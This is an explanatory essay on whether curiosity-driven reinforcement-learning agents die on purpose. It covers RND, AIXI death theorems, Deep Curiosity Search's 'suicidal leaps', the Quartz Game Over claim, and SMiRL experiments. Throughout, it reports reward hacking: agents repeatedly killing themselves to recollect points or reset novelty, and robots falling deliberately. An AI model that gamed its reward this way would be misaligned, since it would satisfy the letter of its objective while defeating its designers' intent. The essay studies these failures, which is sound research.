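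which requires only 23 per cent. With a chance of 25 per cent, the episodic Alice never finds out what is in the room. The non-episodic Alice usually dies in the attempt, but dying isn't her aim. Anyone counting her deaths would have trouble telling her apart from a player who was looking for the Game Over screen.

Burda's team also argued, more generally, that an agent's intrinsic return should reflect all the new states it could find in future, whether in one game or over several. The predictor network keeps its training through a reset, so what the agent learns in one game carries over to the next.

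The large-scale study gave another reason for ignoring the end of the game: the end-of-episode signal reveals something about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a fixed reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score, because longer games score higher. An agent that receives the signal could therefore look curious when it has only learned to survive. To measure curiosity separately, Burda and colleagues removed the signal. Death then becomes "just another transition", which the agent should avoid only if what follows is boring.

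### What happened when the return ran past game over

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues first compared episodic and non-episodic agents on Montezuma's Revenge without giving them access to the game score. They trained five agents of each kind and counted the rooms each one found over its whole training run. The non-episodic agents found more rooms and also scored higher. The best setting combined a non-episodic return with a discount factor of 0.999. One of its five runs found 21 of the 24 rooms, and four reached a best score of 6,700.

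The advantage of a non-episodic novelty bonus shrank when the agents also learned from the game score. Burda and colleagues kept the extrinsic return episodic and varied only whether the novelty bonus was episodic, with a discount factor of 0.99 for both rewards. Agents with the non-episodic bonus again found more rooms, but the gap was smaller and the mean scores were similar. They think the score narrowed the gap by preserving useful behaviour, since an agent that earns points for reaching a place has a reason to return after the novelty has worn off.

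The same comparison tested whether estimating the two returns separately helps. Burda's team expected it to, but when both returns were episodic, a single value function did slightly better than two. They kept two because a single function can't combine a return that stops at game over with one that continues past it.

These results support the Alice argument as far as exploration goes. They don't show how the agents treated death, because the paper gives no death counts for either setting. The non-episodic agents may have found more rooms because they took more risks at difficult obstacles, as Alice would, or they may have learned better for some other reason. Counting game overs per million steps in each group would help settle this.

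The agents in the large-scale study had no score and no end-of-episode signal, so nothing outside the bonus discouraged them from dying. Burda and colleagues found that they avoided it anyway. The paper's explanation is that death sends the agent back to the beginning of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so in the terms used above, V(start) was low.

In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as the ball knocks bricks out, so V(live) stays high while the game continues. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which is the most familiar picture. The agent therefore stays alive to see new patterns, and it collects points as it does so. This observation also lacks a count, but it agrees with the top row of the table, where the present surroundings are more interesting than the start. It provides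 little evidence about games in which the agent gets stuck somewhere dull.

### Restarting the game for points

The argument for a non-episodic return, which counts rewards past game over, applies to novelty but not to the game score. Burda and colleagues warn that if the score were treated the same way, an agent could find a reward near the beginning, deliberately end the game, and repeat this endlessly.

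Suppose that the first reward is worth 1 and lies 100 steps from the start, that the agent needs another 50 steps to die and restart, and that further rewards of 1 lie 300 steps apart. The discount factor for the score is 0.999. Just after collecting the first reward, the agent can restart and collect it again every 150 steps, which is worth

0.999¹⁵⁰ / (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰) ≈ 6.2

or it can play on and collect a new reward every 300 steps, which is worth

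0.999³⁰⁰ / (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) ≈ 2.9

Restarting is more than twice as good as continuing. When rewards are equal, dying and collecting an earlier reward again gives a higher return whenever it takes less time than reaching the next reward, and in Montezuma's Revenge the rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Clipping rewards strengthens the incentive to restart because it removes the advantage of larger rewards deep in the pyramid. An episodic return removes this incentive because rewards collected after a restart don't count towards it.

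An agent can earn the same points for the same key in every new game, but its novelty bonus fades with repetition. Repeatedly dying and restarting is therefore a much less effective way to collect the bonus than to collect points. This difference justifies ending the return from points at game over while letting the novelty return continue across games.

The zeroed-array bug at OpenAI created this incentive. OpenAI reported that the value function looked "suspiciously periodic", but did not say that the agent restarted on purpose. It also reported that performance improved significantly each time the team fixed a bug, but gave no separate figure for this one.

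The periodic pattern would have appeared even if the agent never died deliberately. Every game ends, and with the bug the value estimate includes the first points of the next game. A reward of 1 that comes 100 steps into the next game adds about 0.37 to the estimate 900 steps before game over and about 0.90 at game over. The estimate therefore rises towards the end of every game, when it should fall to zero. The pattern shows that the learning algorithm was counting points from after game over, but it does not show that the policy had begun to exploit them.

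Agents without a novelty bonus have also learned to die repeatedly. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues observed agents in the racing game Road Runner that learned to die so they could replay part of the first level, where they scored more points than in the second. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes an agent that waits until an enemy is right next to it and then jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies too, which earns enough points for an extra life, and the agent does it again. The agent was trained with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's weights and keeps the changes that raise the score. In both games the agent lost lives because doing so raised its score, so repeated self-destruction is not by itself a sign of curiosity.

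### Why the sign of the reward matters

With an episodic return, everything after game over has a value of zero, whatever the agent does. That is the worst available outcome if living brings positive rewards, and the best if living brings negative ones.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a precise version of this. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. AIXI's model of the world gives a probability to each percept, meaning an observation together with a reward, that could follow an action. These probabilities are allowed to add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that no percept follows, in which case the agent sees nothing more and does nothing more:

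probability of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

They first proved that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. The zero follows from the mathematics, so nobody has to write it into the agent's goals. They then considered an agent called AIμ, which knows from the outset how its environment works. They assumed that at least one of its available actions has a nonzero value, since otherwise it has nothing to decide. If all rewards are zero or positive, that action must have a value above zero, and AIμ will never take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a value below zero, and AIμ will take a deadly action as soon as one is available.

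The range of the rewards determines whether the agent protects or destroys itself. Shifting the range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 reverses its behaviour, although the agent still ranks all the outcomes in which it lives in the same order. Subtracting a constant from every reward would normally change nothing, because every option would lose the same amount. But when the agent can die, only the options that keep it alive lose that amount at every future step.

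The earlier example shows how this works for a novelty bonus. Suppose a programmer subtracts 0.02 from the reward at every step, including the step on which the agent dies, to make the agent hurry. The room that paid 0.01 now pays −0.01, and staying in it is worth −1.0. For the episodic agent, dying is worth b − 0.02, which is better than −1.0 even if b is zero. This agent will now choose death every time, where before it stopped after three. For the non-episodic agent, the start falls from 0.4 to −1.6, and the condition becomes

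b − 0.02 + 0.99 × (−1.6) > −1.0

which again requires b to exceed 0.604. The penalty follows this agent into the next game, so dying doesn't help it to escape. A non-episodic return makes death cheaper when rewards are positive, but it also removes the incentive to die that comes from negative ones.

The bonuses in ICM, RND and count-based methods are squared errors or inverse counts, so they are never negative. The part of the theorem that rules out a benefit from dying appears to cover them, provided that death itself brings no reward. If the last screen before game over is new, the agent gets b for it, and an episodic agent may then choose to die even though its rewards are positive. The danger from negative rewards arises with penalties and with agents that aim to avoid surprise, some of which could gain by ending the episode early.

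Martin and colleagues caution that real, computable agents may behave differently from the ideal ones in their proofs. One relevant difference is that an Atari agent can learn from its deaths. AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never observe its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, and its estimate of the probability of dying on the course it actually takes goes to zero however large the true probability is. An Atari agent dies thousands of times during training, and the algorithm learns from what came before each death and, with a non-episodic return, from what came after.

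### Choosing the sign in practice

The designers of an exploration method called episodic curiosity had to deal with the sign directly. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, gave their agent a memory of places it has visited in the current episode. A neural network estimates whether the agent could get from any of the remembered views to the present one in a few steps. The output C is close to 1 if it could and close to 0 if the present view is far from everything in memory. The bonus is

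i = α (β − C)

where α sets the size of the bonus and β its sign. With β = 1 the bonus is never negative. With β = 0.5 a new view earns up to 0.5α, but a familiar one costs the agent up to the same amount. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, show a map of an agent running in circles, on which the reward turns negative once the agent has completed its first lap.

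Savinov and colleagues note that β could bias episodes to be shorter or longer. They found that 0.5 works well when every episode has the same length, and they prefer 1 when the length can vary. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, an agent in completely familiar surroundings can lose 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, staying there forever gives a discounted return of −50, so the agent would gain by ending the episode if it could. In a fixed-length episode it can't, and can only improve its reward by finding somewhere new.

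One experiment used β = 1 for a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, whose episode ends early if its body rises too high or sinks too low. A comparison ant received a reward of 1 for every step it survived. After 10 million steps with no other task, the experiment measured how many grid cells each agent had covered.

| Reward | Cells covered | Behaviour in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (random policy) | 1.4 | The ant's episode ends quickly |
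| +1 per step | 1.7 | It survives for longer but hardly moves |
| Episodic curiosity, β = 1 | 5.0 | It moves around the environment |

The ant with the survival reward stayed alive and had no reason to do anything else, as the inequality predicts for a constant positive reward. The curious ant also had to stay upright to keep collecting its bonus, and it covered three times as much ground. Savinov and colleagues did not test the ant with β = 0.5, which would have shown whether it learned to fall over.

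### Memories that reset with the game

The argument so far depends on the start of the game becoming dull, which happens if the agent's record of what it has seen lasts for the whole of training, as it does in RND and ICM. Other bonuses use a memory that covers only the current episode. Savinov's agent begins each episode with an empty memory and compares every view with what is in it, so the opening screen is as new to it in the ten-thousandth game as in the first.

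If an agent's novelty memory is wiped whenever the game resets, a reset can be valuable in itself. Suppose a fresh game gives a bonus of 0.02 per step for its first 500 steps, which is worth about 2 with γ = 0.99, and the agent has used up the novelty nearby. Dying makes the full bonus available again, however many times the agent has died before. If an unvisited room would be worth as much as a fresh start, the agent does best to die whenever a skull is closer than the next new room.

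This requires a return that runs on past the point where the memory is wiped. The possible combinations have quite different effects.

| Novelty memory | Return stops at the reset | Return continues through the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts for all of training | Only the bonus for dying can attract the agent, and it fades | The agent also gets the start, which becomes dull |
| Wiped at the reset | Only the bonus for dying can attract the agent, but it is as large every time | The agent gets the start as good as new, every time |

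Savinov's agents had their memory wiped between episodes, but they maximised the sum of rewards within a single episode, so a fresh memory in the next one had no value to them. Their mazes also had no deadly objects, and most episodes ran for a fixed time.

Bonuses of this kind are still used. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) gives its agents a bonus based on a table of visit counts that returns to zero whenever the environment resets. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies two bonuses, E3B and NovelD. E3B measures how much the current observation differs from earlier ones in the same episode. NovelD rewards the agent when a step leads to a screen with a higher RND error than the last, but only on the first visit to that screen in the episode. After a reset, the agent can receive the NovelD bonus for the same screen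 again, although the amount still shrinks as the RND predictor learns.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked the lifelong and episodic bonuses during training on four tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon puzzles. The lifelong bonus started high, dropped quickly and then kept falling. The episodic bonus varied much less and was larger than the lifelong bonus for most of the training. At one stage it rose, which the paper interprets as a sign that the agent was learning to maximise it. Under an episodic bonus, starting a new episode can therefore stay rewarding long after a lifelong bonus would have made it worthless. The measurements don't show whether any agent ended an episode early to start another.

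### The suicidal leaps

In one experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, agents did seem to die in order to erase the record of where they had been. *Deep Curiosity Search* (Stanton and Clune, 2018) divided each room into square tiles and gave the agent a reward of 1 for touching a tile for the first time. The program read the character's position from the console's memory, so the reward involved no prediction. It normally erased the record of visited tiles once per game, after the agent had lost all its lives.

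Wiping the agent's record of visited places for each new game gives it a reason to return to them. An agent with a lifelong record may explore a hallway with a locked door early in training, find nothing there, and stop earning novelty rewards for visiting it. When it later finds the key elsewhere, it has no incentive to go back. With a fresh record in every game, it is rewarded for visiting the hallway again. The method reached a median score of 3,500 over 25 runs, and the best agent explored 15 rooms.

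In the paper's supplement, Stanton and Clune varied how often the record was wiped. Agents scored no points when it was never wiped, apparently because the reward ran out before they could learn from it. They also scored no points when it was wiped after every lost life. Videos of these latter agents suggested that they had fallen into a loop. They made many "suicidal leaps", earning rewards for new tiles on the way down, and then lost a life, which made all the tiles new again.

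A rough calculation shows why this could pay. Suppose a leap takes the character through four new tiles and the agent can repeat it every 30 steps. With γ = 0.99 and a return that continues after a lost life, leaping forever is worth about

4 / (1 − 0.99³⁰) ≈ 15.4

A careful agent that climbs down ladders and reaches a new tile every ten steps would get about 10.5, even if it never ran out of tiles. Leaping is better because the agent reaches tiles faster by falling, and wiping the record of visited tiles lets the same ones count as new again.

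If the return stopped at each lost life, the leap would be worth only about 4, and the careful route would be better for an agent that knew how to follow it. Early in training, an agent doesn't know how, and it usually dies soon after leaving the platform anyway. A quick leap may therefore be the best thing it has discovered, and the reward for leaping never fades enough to push it towards something else. Stanton and Clune call the behaviour a local optimum, which fits both explanations.

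The evidence is thin, consisting of a few lines in a supplement, based on watching videos, with no count of the leaps or of the agents that made them. Still, this appears to be the only case in the research literature where a reward for novelty seems to have taught agents to throw away life after life. It occurred under the conditions in which, according to the inequality, death is most attractive. The agents never found any of the game's own rewards, so those rewards could not prevent the behaviour. The case concerns lost lives rather than game over, and Stanton and Clune describe no such loop in the agents whose record lasted for the whole game.

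Running the experiment twice more would separate the two explanations. Both runs would keep the wipe at each lost life, but the return would stop there in one and continue in the other. If the leaps disappeared when the return stopped, the agents had been dying so that the tiles would become rewarding again. If they kept leaping, they had learned to jump before they learned to climb.

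## Did curious agents die on purpose to see the Game Over screen?

The best-known claim that a curious agent killed itself comes from the news site Quartz, which reported in August 2018 that OpenAI's agent would sometimes "die on purpose just to see the Game Over screen". The article was based on the large-scale study of curiosity-driven learning by Burda and colleagues, which contains no such finding and says that the agents avoided dying. Neither account includes a count of deaths, so the study's is stronger mainly because it comes from the people who ran the experiment. In this section, "death" means game over, except where the text mentions a lost life.

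### Where the claim came from

Burda and colleagues released the study on 13 August 2018, and Quartz covered it within ten days. The RND paper, whose agent danced with skulls, appeared more than two months later, so the Quartz article was about a different agent. Quartz said the researchers had found that agents died deliberately, but it didn't name a game or point to a video or a figure. The claim is half of a sentence that also says agents became absorbed in a television with a remote control.

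The paper's graphs confirm the television half, showing how much a television in one of the mazes slowed learning. Harri Edwards, one of the study's lead authors, told Quartz that the agent could sometimes stop watching the television. That agrees with the paper, in which some agents eventually learned to reach the goal despite the television. But all the remarks Quartz attributes to Edwards are about the television.

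The article is accurate where we can check it, and Quartz had talked to Edwards, who knew the experiments first-hand. We can only guess where the claim about deliberate deaths came from. Edwards may have mentioned them in a part of the conversation that Quartz didn't report. The claim could also come from a misreading of the paper, which discusses game over under the heading "Death is not the end" and describes dying as an ordinary event that the agent should avoid only if it is boring. A hurried reader could take this to mean that the agents tried to die.

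The articles that followed add no evidence. The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day* (2018) credited Quartz but left out the claim about deliberate deaths, and quoted the study's passage about an agent that stays alive in Breakout. Next Nature ran the same passage in October 2018. Best of AI's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* repeated the claim, but only in a summary of the Quartz article. A week after The Next Web's piece, The Economist's *A sense of curiosity is helpful for artificial intelligence* (2018) said the opposite, "Dying is also boring", and quoted the paper in support.

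### What the study reported about death

The study was a good place to look for deliberate death because almost nothing in its design discouraged it. In the main experiments, Burda and colleagues trained the agents without the game score or the end-of-episode signal, so agents lost no points by dying and could detect a game over only from what appeared on the screen. The 54 environments included 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two mazes and two simulated robot tasks.

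The paper reports in one sentence that the agents avoided dying. That sentence refers to "the games" in general, and the paper gives no death rate for any of them.

The closest measurement is in the appendix, which plots average episode length during training for eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Length is a poor substitute for a count of deaths, though longer games would mean that an agent was reaching game over less often, which would count against a habit of dying. Pong, the only game whose curve Burda and colleagues discuss, has no deaths, since a match ends when one side has 21 points. The agent's matches got longer while its scores levelled off, and they concluded that it was maximising the number of times the ball bounced. An average over many games could also hide a few deliberate deaths, and Quartz claimed only that these happened "sometimes".

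Burda and Edwards described their agents' behaviour again that autumn, in an article for OpenAI and in conversation with The Verge. The OpenAI article gives examples of what curious agents do in Breakout, Pong, Bowling and Mario. The Verge article, which Low (2018) reposted in *How Helping AI To Be Curious Helps Machines Learn*, covers long rallies in Pong and the noisy-TV problem. Neither article contains a first-hand report of an agent dying on purpose, nor does the paper, its appendix or the text of the project's website.

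Burda and Edwards don't report any agent dying on purpose to see the Game Over screen. This is some evidence that they never saw it happen, because they did publish odd behaviour around danger when they saw it. An agent that killed itself to look at a screen would have been at least as memorable as the skulls in Montezuma's Revenge, which have their own passage in the RND paper.

The project page for the study by Burda and colleagues also offers gameplay videos from all 54 environments in a single 32-megabyte download. At about 0.6 megabytes per environment, the clips are probably short. A short clip could show an agent dying, but not whether it died more often than an agent with no interest in the death screen.

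### Why the Breakout agent stays alive

Breakout is the paper's only worked example of an agent avoiding death. Each brick the ball knocks out gives the agent a new pattern, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall.

OpenAI later reported that the bonus in this game spiked early in training, when the agent saw a new arrangement of bricks, and again after several hours, when it cleared the wall for the first time. Clearing the wall brings up a full wall, as losing a game does, so a familiar picture can evidently produce a large bonus if the agent reaches it in an unfamiliar way. This is because the study's bonus depends on the step from one observation to the next. After thousands of lost games, the step from a missed ball to a full wall was easy to predict, but the step from the last brick to a full wall was new.

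By the same reasoning, a game over can surprise the agent the first few times, even though it leads back to the most familiar place in the game. The surprise should fade once the agent has learned what follows.

The rising score in Breakout supports the claim that the agent learned to stay alive, since missing the ball is the only way to lose a life and hitting it is the only way to score. But it doesn't show that the agent was avoiding death itself. An agent rewarded only for seeing new patterns of bricks would also have to keep the ball in play and would get the same score, even if game over had no effect on its reward. Telling the two apart would require a game in which seeking new things and staying safe take different actions.

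### Could both accounts be true?

Burda and colleagues say that agents avoid death because it returns them to a dull opening they already know. Quartz's claim is about the death screen itself. The value of the start and the one-off bonus for dying are separate terms in the inequality for when an agent gains by dying. An agent could find the opening dull and the death screen new, and its choice would depend on which effect was larger.

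Popular accounts often mention only one of the two terms. Isegoria's *Thoughtful curiosity builds knowledge, and knowledge builds thoughtful curiosity* (2024) quotes the writer Janelle Shane, at second hand, as saying that a curious AI avoids monsters and pits because they lead to "the same boring death sequence". This assumes the death screen is already familiar. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, a 2021 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, the author says that being sent back to the beginning is "an intrinsic punishment" for an agent that seeks novelty. Strictly speaking, the agent receives no penalty and loses only the novelty it could have found by playing on.

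Timing is the simplest way to reconcile the two accounts. A death screen is new early in training and could attract the agent then, but later it would be as dull as everything else the agent knows. A rough calculation suggests that this early period would be short. The study usually ran 128 copies of a game and collected 128 steps from each before updating the networks, or 16,384 decisions per update. If a beginner's game lasts 200 decisions, or about 13 seconds, the agents go through about 82 game overs before the first update. A count-like bonus of 1/√n would by then have fallen to 0.11 for the next death, and to 0.011 after a hundred updates and about 8,200 game overs. A run of 100 million frames contains about 1,500 updates, so the first hundred take up about 7 per cent of training.

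At that stage nearly everything else in the game is new too, so death is only one of many things that could attract the agent. The agent also plays badly and dies constantly, so someone watching could easily mistake some of its deaths for deliberate ones.

### A death screen that stays surprising

A death screen could also keep producing curiosity rewards if the agent's memory is short. The study's agents based each prediction on the last four images and kept each action for four frames, so they could look back only about a quarter of a second. In Super Mario Bros., the screen goes black when Mario dies, and then the level restarts. If the black screen lasts longer than a quarter of a second, all four images are black and the network can't predict how soon the level will return.

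Suppose the screen stays black for N steps. The best the network can do is to predict a mixture, in which "still black" has a weight of 1 − 1/N and "the level returns" has a weight of 1/N. Let D be the squared distance between the features of these two possible observations. The network then makes a small error of D/N² on each of the N − 1 steps when the screen stays black, and a large error of (1 − 1/N)² D when the level returns. The total for one death is

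(N − 1) D/N² + (1 − 1/N)² D = (1 − 1/N) D

If the black screen lasts two seconds, or 30 steps, the total is about 0.97 D, so practice can remove only 3 per cent of the surprise. If the agent could see a countdown, practice would bring the error close to zero. Without one, the black screen would act as a small "noisy TV", a lasting source of surprise that the agent can reach only by dying.

This is an inference from the design, and some evidence points against it. Burda and colleagues warn that missing information can trap an agent in the same way as true randomness, but they did not observe this in their experiments on games. The agent would also get the bonus only once per death, and would then have to replay an opening it knows well. Features from the inverse model also tend to leave out anything the agent can't influence, such as the length of a black screen. If the effect exists, it should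 be stronger in the agents that used random features.

The answer also depends on whether the agent sees a death screen at all. Old console games differ in what they show when the player loses, and some have no separate screen. If the training program restarts the game the moment it ends, the agent sees the opening screen next instead of a Game Over screen. This makes Super Mario Bros. a more likely source for the Quartz claim than most of the Atari games. But curiosity also worked unusually well in that game. With 2,048 copies running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. An agent that regularly died to see a black screen is unlikely to have got that far, although it might have died for that reason earlier in training.

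### Flashing scoreboards and broken screens

An agent could plausibly play for the sake of a screen effect, and Bowling may be an example. OpenAI reported that an agent trained only on curiosity played the game better than agents trained directly on the usual clipped version of its score. Burda and Edwards think the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict. They don't describe testing this, for instance by training the same agent with the scoreboard covered, so it remains a conjecture.

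The Bowling case makes the Quartz claim more plausible, but the appeal of a still Game Over screen would fade sooner. Flashing that the agent can't predict keeps producing curiosity reward however often the agent sees it, while a still picture with the same words soon stops doing so. A strike also lets the game continue. A Game Over screen could hold an agent's attention in the same way only if something about it, such as its duration, remained unpredictable.

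In two-player Pong, a curious agent controlled both paddles and learned to keep the ball in play for longer and longer. The matches got so long that the emulator, the program that imitates the console, began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to the controls. The agent reached this end screen of sorts by prolonging the match. It can't have been aiming for the screen before it had ever appeared, though Christian jokes that an agent seeking novelty would find it "totally delightful". OpenAI says that when the agent played the game's built-in opponent, it also tried to prolong play instead of winning. Both observations are more consistent with an agent that avoids restarts than one that seeks them.

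### Why low scores don't show that agents wanted to die

In some Atari games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents scored lower than an agent that pressed buttons at random. In some environments, according to the paper, the agent even seemed to minimise its score. The agents failed to beat random play in between a quarter and a third of the 48 games, depending on the features and the stage of training. These results could easily be read as signs of self-destruction.

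A low score doesn't show that an agent died early. Ice Hockey is a timed match between two teams, and the player has no lives to lose, so a low score can only mean that the agent let in goals or failed to score them. In Atlantis, the player fires at ships passing over a city, and the game ends when the ships have destroyed it. An agent might get half the usual points because it lost the city in half the usual time, or because it survived the usual time but shot down half as many ships.

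Burda and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores, neither of which requires the agent to die on purpose. The points may have little to do with the agent's curiosity reward, or the agent may explore inefficiently.

### How to find out

To test this properly, researchers would first train agents on the curiosity bonus alone, without an end-of-episode signal, and count game overs per 100,000 decisions throughout training. An agent that acts at random would provide a baseline. If curious agents die to see the screen and stop doing so as the screen loses its novelty, their death rate should rise above the baseline early on and then fall.

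A higher death rate wouldn't be enough to show that curious agents died on purpose, because they travel further than random agents and so meet more enemies and pits. In Super Mario Bros., for example, a player that stays near the start will fall into few pits. Researchers could correct for this by starting both agents from saved mid-game positions, each with a deadly object and a safe way out. Suppose the random agent dies within 50 steps in 5 per cent of 1,000 attempts, and the curious agent in 10 per cent. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so chance variation between attempts would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers would also need to train the agent from scratch several times, since one training run might produce a habit that another doesn't. The 2018 study normally used three runs per game.

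To find out whether agents die in order to see the Game Over screen, researchers would have to train new agents with a different screen or a different reward for seeing it.

| Version of the game | Result to expect if agents die to see the screen |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Extra deaths early in training, fewer later |
| Death screen left in place, but no bonus on the steps that show it | The extra deaths disappear |
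| Death screen cut, so that the game jumps straight to the start | Fewer extra deaths, though the jump itself is a surprise at first |
| A different picture after every death | Extra deaths throughout training |
| A different picture after a harmless event, such as touching a wall | The agent seeks out the harmless event instead |

The version with no bonus for the death screen is the most direct test of the Quartz claim, because it leaves the rest of the game unchanged. If the extra deaths continued, the agents would be dying for some other reason, perhaps to get back to a more interesting part of the game. The version with a new picture after every death would show whether a novelty-seeking agent can learn to kill itself for a picture at all. It can't show what the 2018 agents did, because the new pictures give the agent an added reason to die.

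Nobody appears to have published such a test, although Burda and colleagues released their training code and environments along with the paper.

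## What happened in VizDoom, Tetris and other games where danger comes to the agent?

The reports on Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout include no death counts, but researchers measured harm in Tetris and the shooter Doom. In both games, novelty-seeking agents did worse as training went on, while agents trained to avoid surprise learned to protect themselves. But the surprise-avoiding agents were also self-destructive, ending games as fast as they could until the researchers made the Doom player invulnerable and let Tetris continue after a loss. In this section, "death" means that the Tetris blocks reach the top of the board or a shooter's player runs out of health.

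### Stable and unstable environments

In TakeCover, one of the VizDoom scenarios, danger and novelty both come to the agent. Monsters appear over time and throw fireballs at the agent, which can only move left or right and is an easy target if it stands still. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, an agent on the starting platform is safe and sees almost nothing new until it leaves.

Researchers call an environment unstable if it keeps changing whatever the agent does, and stable if little happens until the agent acts. The difference can be expressed as entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's experience is. If p(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, the entropy is

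H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

An agent that never leaves one state has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its time equally among 100 states has an entropy of log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. An idle agent's entropy is already close to the minimum in a stable environment, but it is high in an unstable one, where the agent needs skill to lower it.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared agents rewarded for surprise with agents rewarded for avoiding it in two small grid games. In a static maze, the surprise-seeking agent had much higher entropy than an agent acting at random, while the surprise-avoiding agent had slightly lower entropy. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies that the agent could catch, the surprise-avoiding agent made the bigger difference to entropy, because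 catching butterflies made the scene more predictable.

The main comparison of the two kinds of agent comes from *SMiRL* (2019), which went through several versions between December 2019 and February 2021. The final version measures instability by the difference in entropy between the states that different agents encounter, which it calls an entropy gap. Its figure for RND in TakeCover is unreliable, because one table gives −1.2 while the raw numbers in another give +1.2. The sign determines which agent encountered more varied states, so this figure can't show how unstable TakeCover is. The description of the game is better evidence of instability, since the fireballs arrive whatever the player does.

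### How an agent learns to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *SMiRL*, reversed the usual aim of curiosity. Their agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has visited in the current episode, and its reward for arriving in state s is

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability, or for continuous quantities the probability density, that the model gives to that state. The surprise is −log p(s), so the agent earns most in familiar states. The method's name, SMiRL, is short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning".

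Their Tetris board was 4 columns wide and 10 rows high, and each piece covered three squares. For every cell i, the model records θᵢ, the fraction of past boards on which that cell was filled. With sᵢ = 1 for a cell that is filled now and 0 for an empty one, the reward is

r = Σ [sᵢ log θᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − θᵢ)]

If a cell near the top was filled on 10 per cent of past boards, leaving it empty adds log 0.9, or about −0.11, to the reward, and filling it adds log 0.1, or about −2.30. Filling the cell therefore lowers the reward about twenty times as much as leaving it empty. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) reports that the model learns to predict blocks only in the bottom row, which encourages the agent to clear rows before the board fills up. The reward includes no points for clearing a row and no penalty for losing.

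In VizDoom, the model gives each pixel of a 10-by-13 image its own normal distribution. A fireball about to hit the player probably changes more pixels than a distant one, so an agent that dodges sees fewer unusual images. This is an inference from the design, but it fits a warning from Berseth and colleagues that the choice of observations strongly influences what a surprise-minimising agent does. If an injury hardly changed the image, the agent would have little reason to avoid it.

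The SMiRL agent can also accept more surprise now to have less later. In the navigation game HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent until it finds randomly placed doors to a room the enemies can't enter. The agent learned to search for the doors, even though searching exposed it to more surprise than it faced at the start.

### What the counts showed

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with ICM, RND and an agent trained directly on the task's reward. For the games, they used six training runs per method in the final version of the paper, up from five in an earlier version.

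In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues counted cleared rows and deaths in episodes of 100 steps, with one piece dropped at each step. After 2,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and didn't die, matching the agent trained on the task reward. The novelty-seeking agents, ICM and RND, made more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and got worse with training. In TakeCover, which was scored by fireball hits, SMiRL learned to dodge almost as well as the agent trained on the task reward, while ICM and RND again got worse. The results are reported as curves, which show the direction of the change more clearly than its size.

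The Tetris result agrees with a later experiment by Hugessen's team, which included Berseth. They trained one agent to minimise surprise, with log p(s) as its reward, and another to maximise it, with −log p(s), using five training runs for each. These rewards differed only in sign, whereas ICM and RND also differ from SMiRL in other ways, such as what they predict and how long they remember it. The surprise-minimising agent consistently survived to the limit of 200 steps, and the researchers don't list the surprise-maximising agent among those that did. Minimising surprise also gave the agent a better learning signal than the reward for clearing rows.

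DefendTheLine, the other VizDoom scenario, is weaker evidence of harm. Its monsters can advance on the player, who can shoot back but has limited ammunition. The agent earned 1 point for every step it stayed alive, and Berseth and colleagues added either a SMiRL bonus or a novelty bonus to that reward. The agent learned to survive faster with the SMiRL bonus than with the novelty bonus or the survival reward alone. Familiarity was therefore more useful than novelty for learning to survive, but this doesn't show that the novelty bonus made the agent seek danger.

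### The robots that jumped

Berseth and colleagues found more dramatic behaviour in simulated humanoid robots than in games. In the Cliff task, the robot starts at the edge of a cliff in a random pose, moving forwards at 1 metre per second. In Treadmill, it stands on a platform that carries it backwards at the same speed. In Pedestal, it has to balance on a narrow column while random forces push it and boxes of various sizes hit it.

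The researchers measured the proportion of episodes in which the robot fell. They counted a fall when any part of it other than the feet touched the ground, or when it was at least 5 metres below the platform or cliff. The final version used 12 training runs per method, up from three.

The SMiRL robot learned to brace itself against the ground at the cliff's edge, to jump forwards on the treadmill and to stay on the pedestal. The novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, and rolled around on the treadmill. Berseth describes their behaviour as "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls".

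The researchers counted the falls, but "jumped" is their description of the movement. A robot that starts at the edge with forward speed will often go over unless it learns to stop, so poor balance alone could explain a high rate of falls. Jumping suggests that the robot actively propelled itself over the edge. A tumbling body passes through many more positions than a standing one, so falling provides more novelty. Falling also has no lasting consequence for the robot, because its reward contains no penalty for damage and each new episode puts it back on the cliff.

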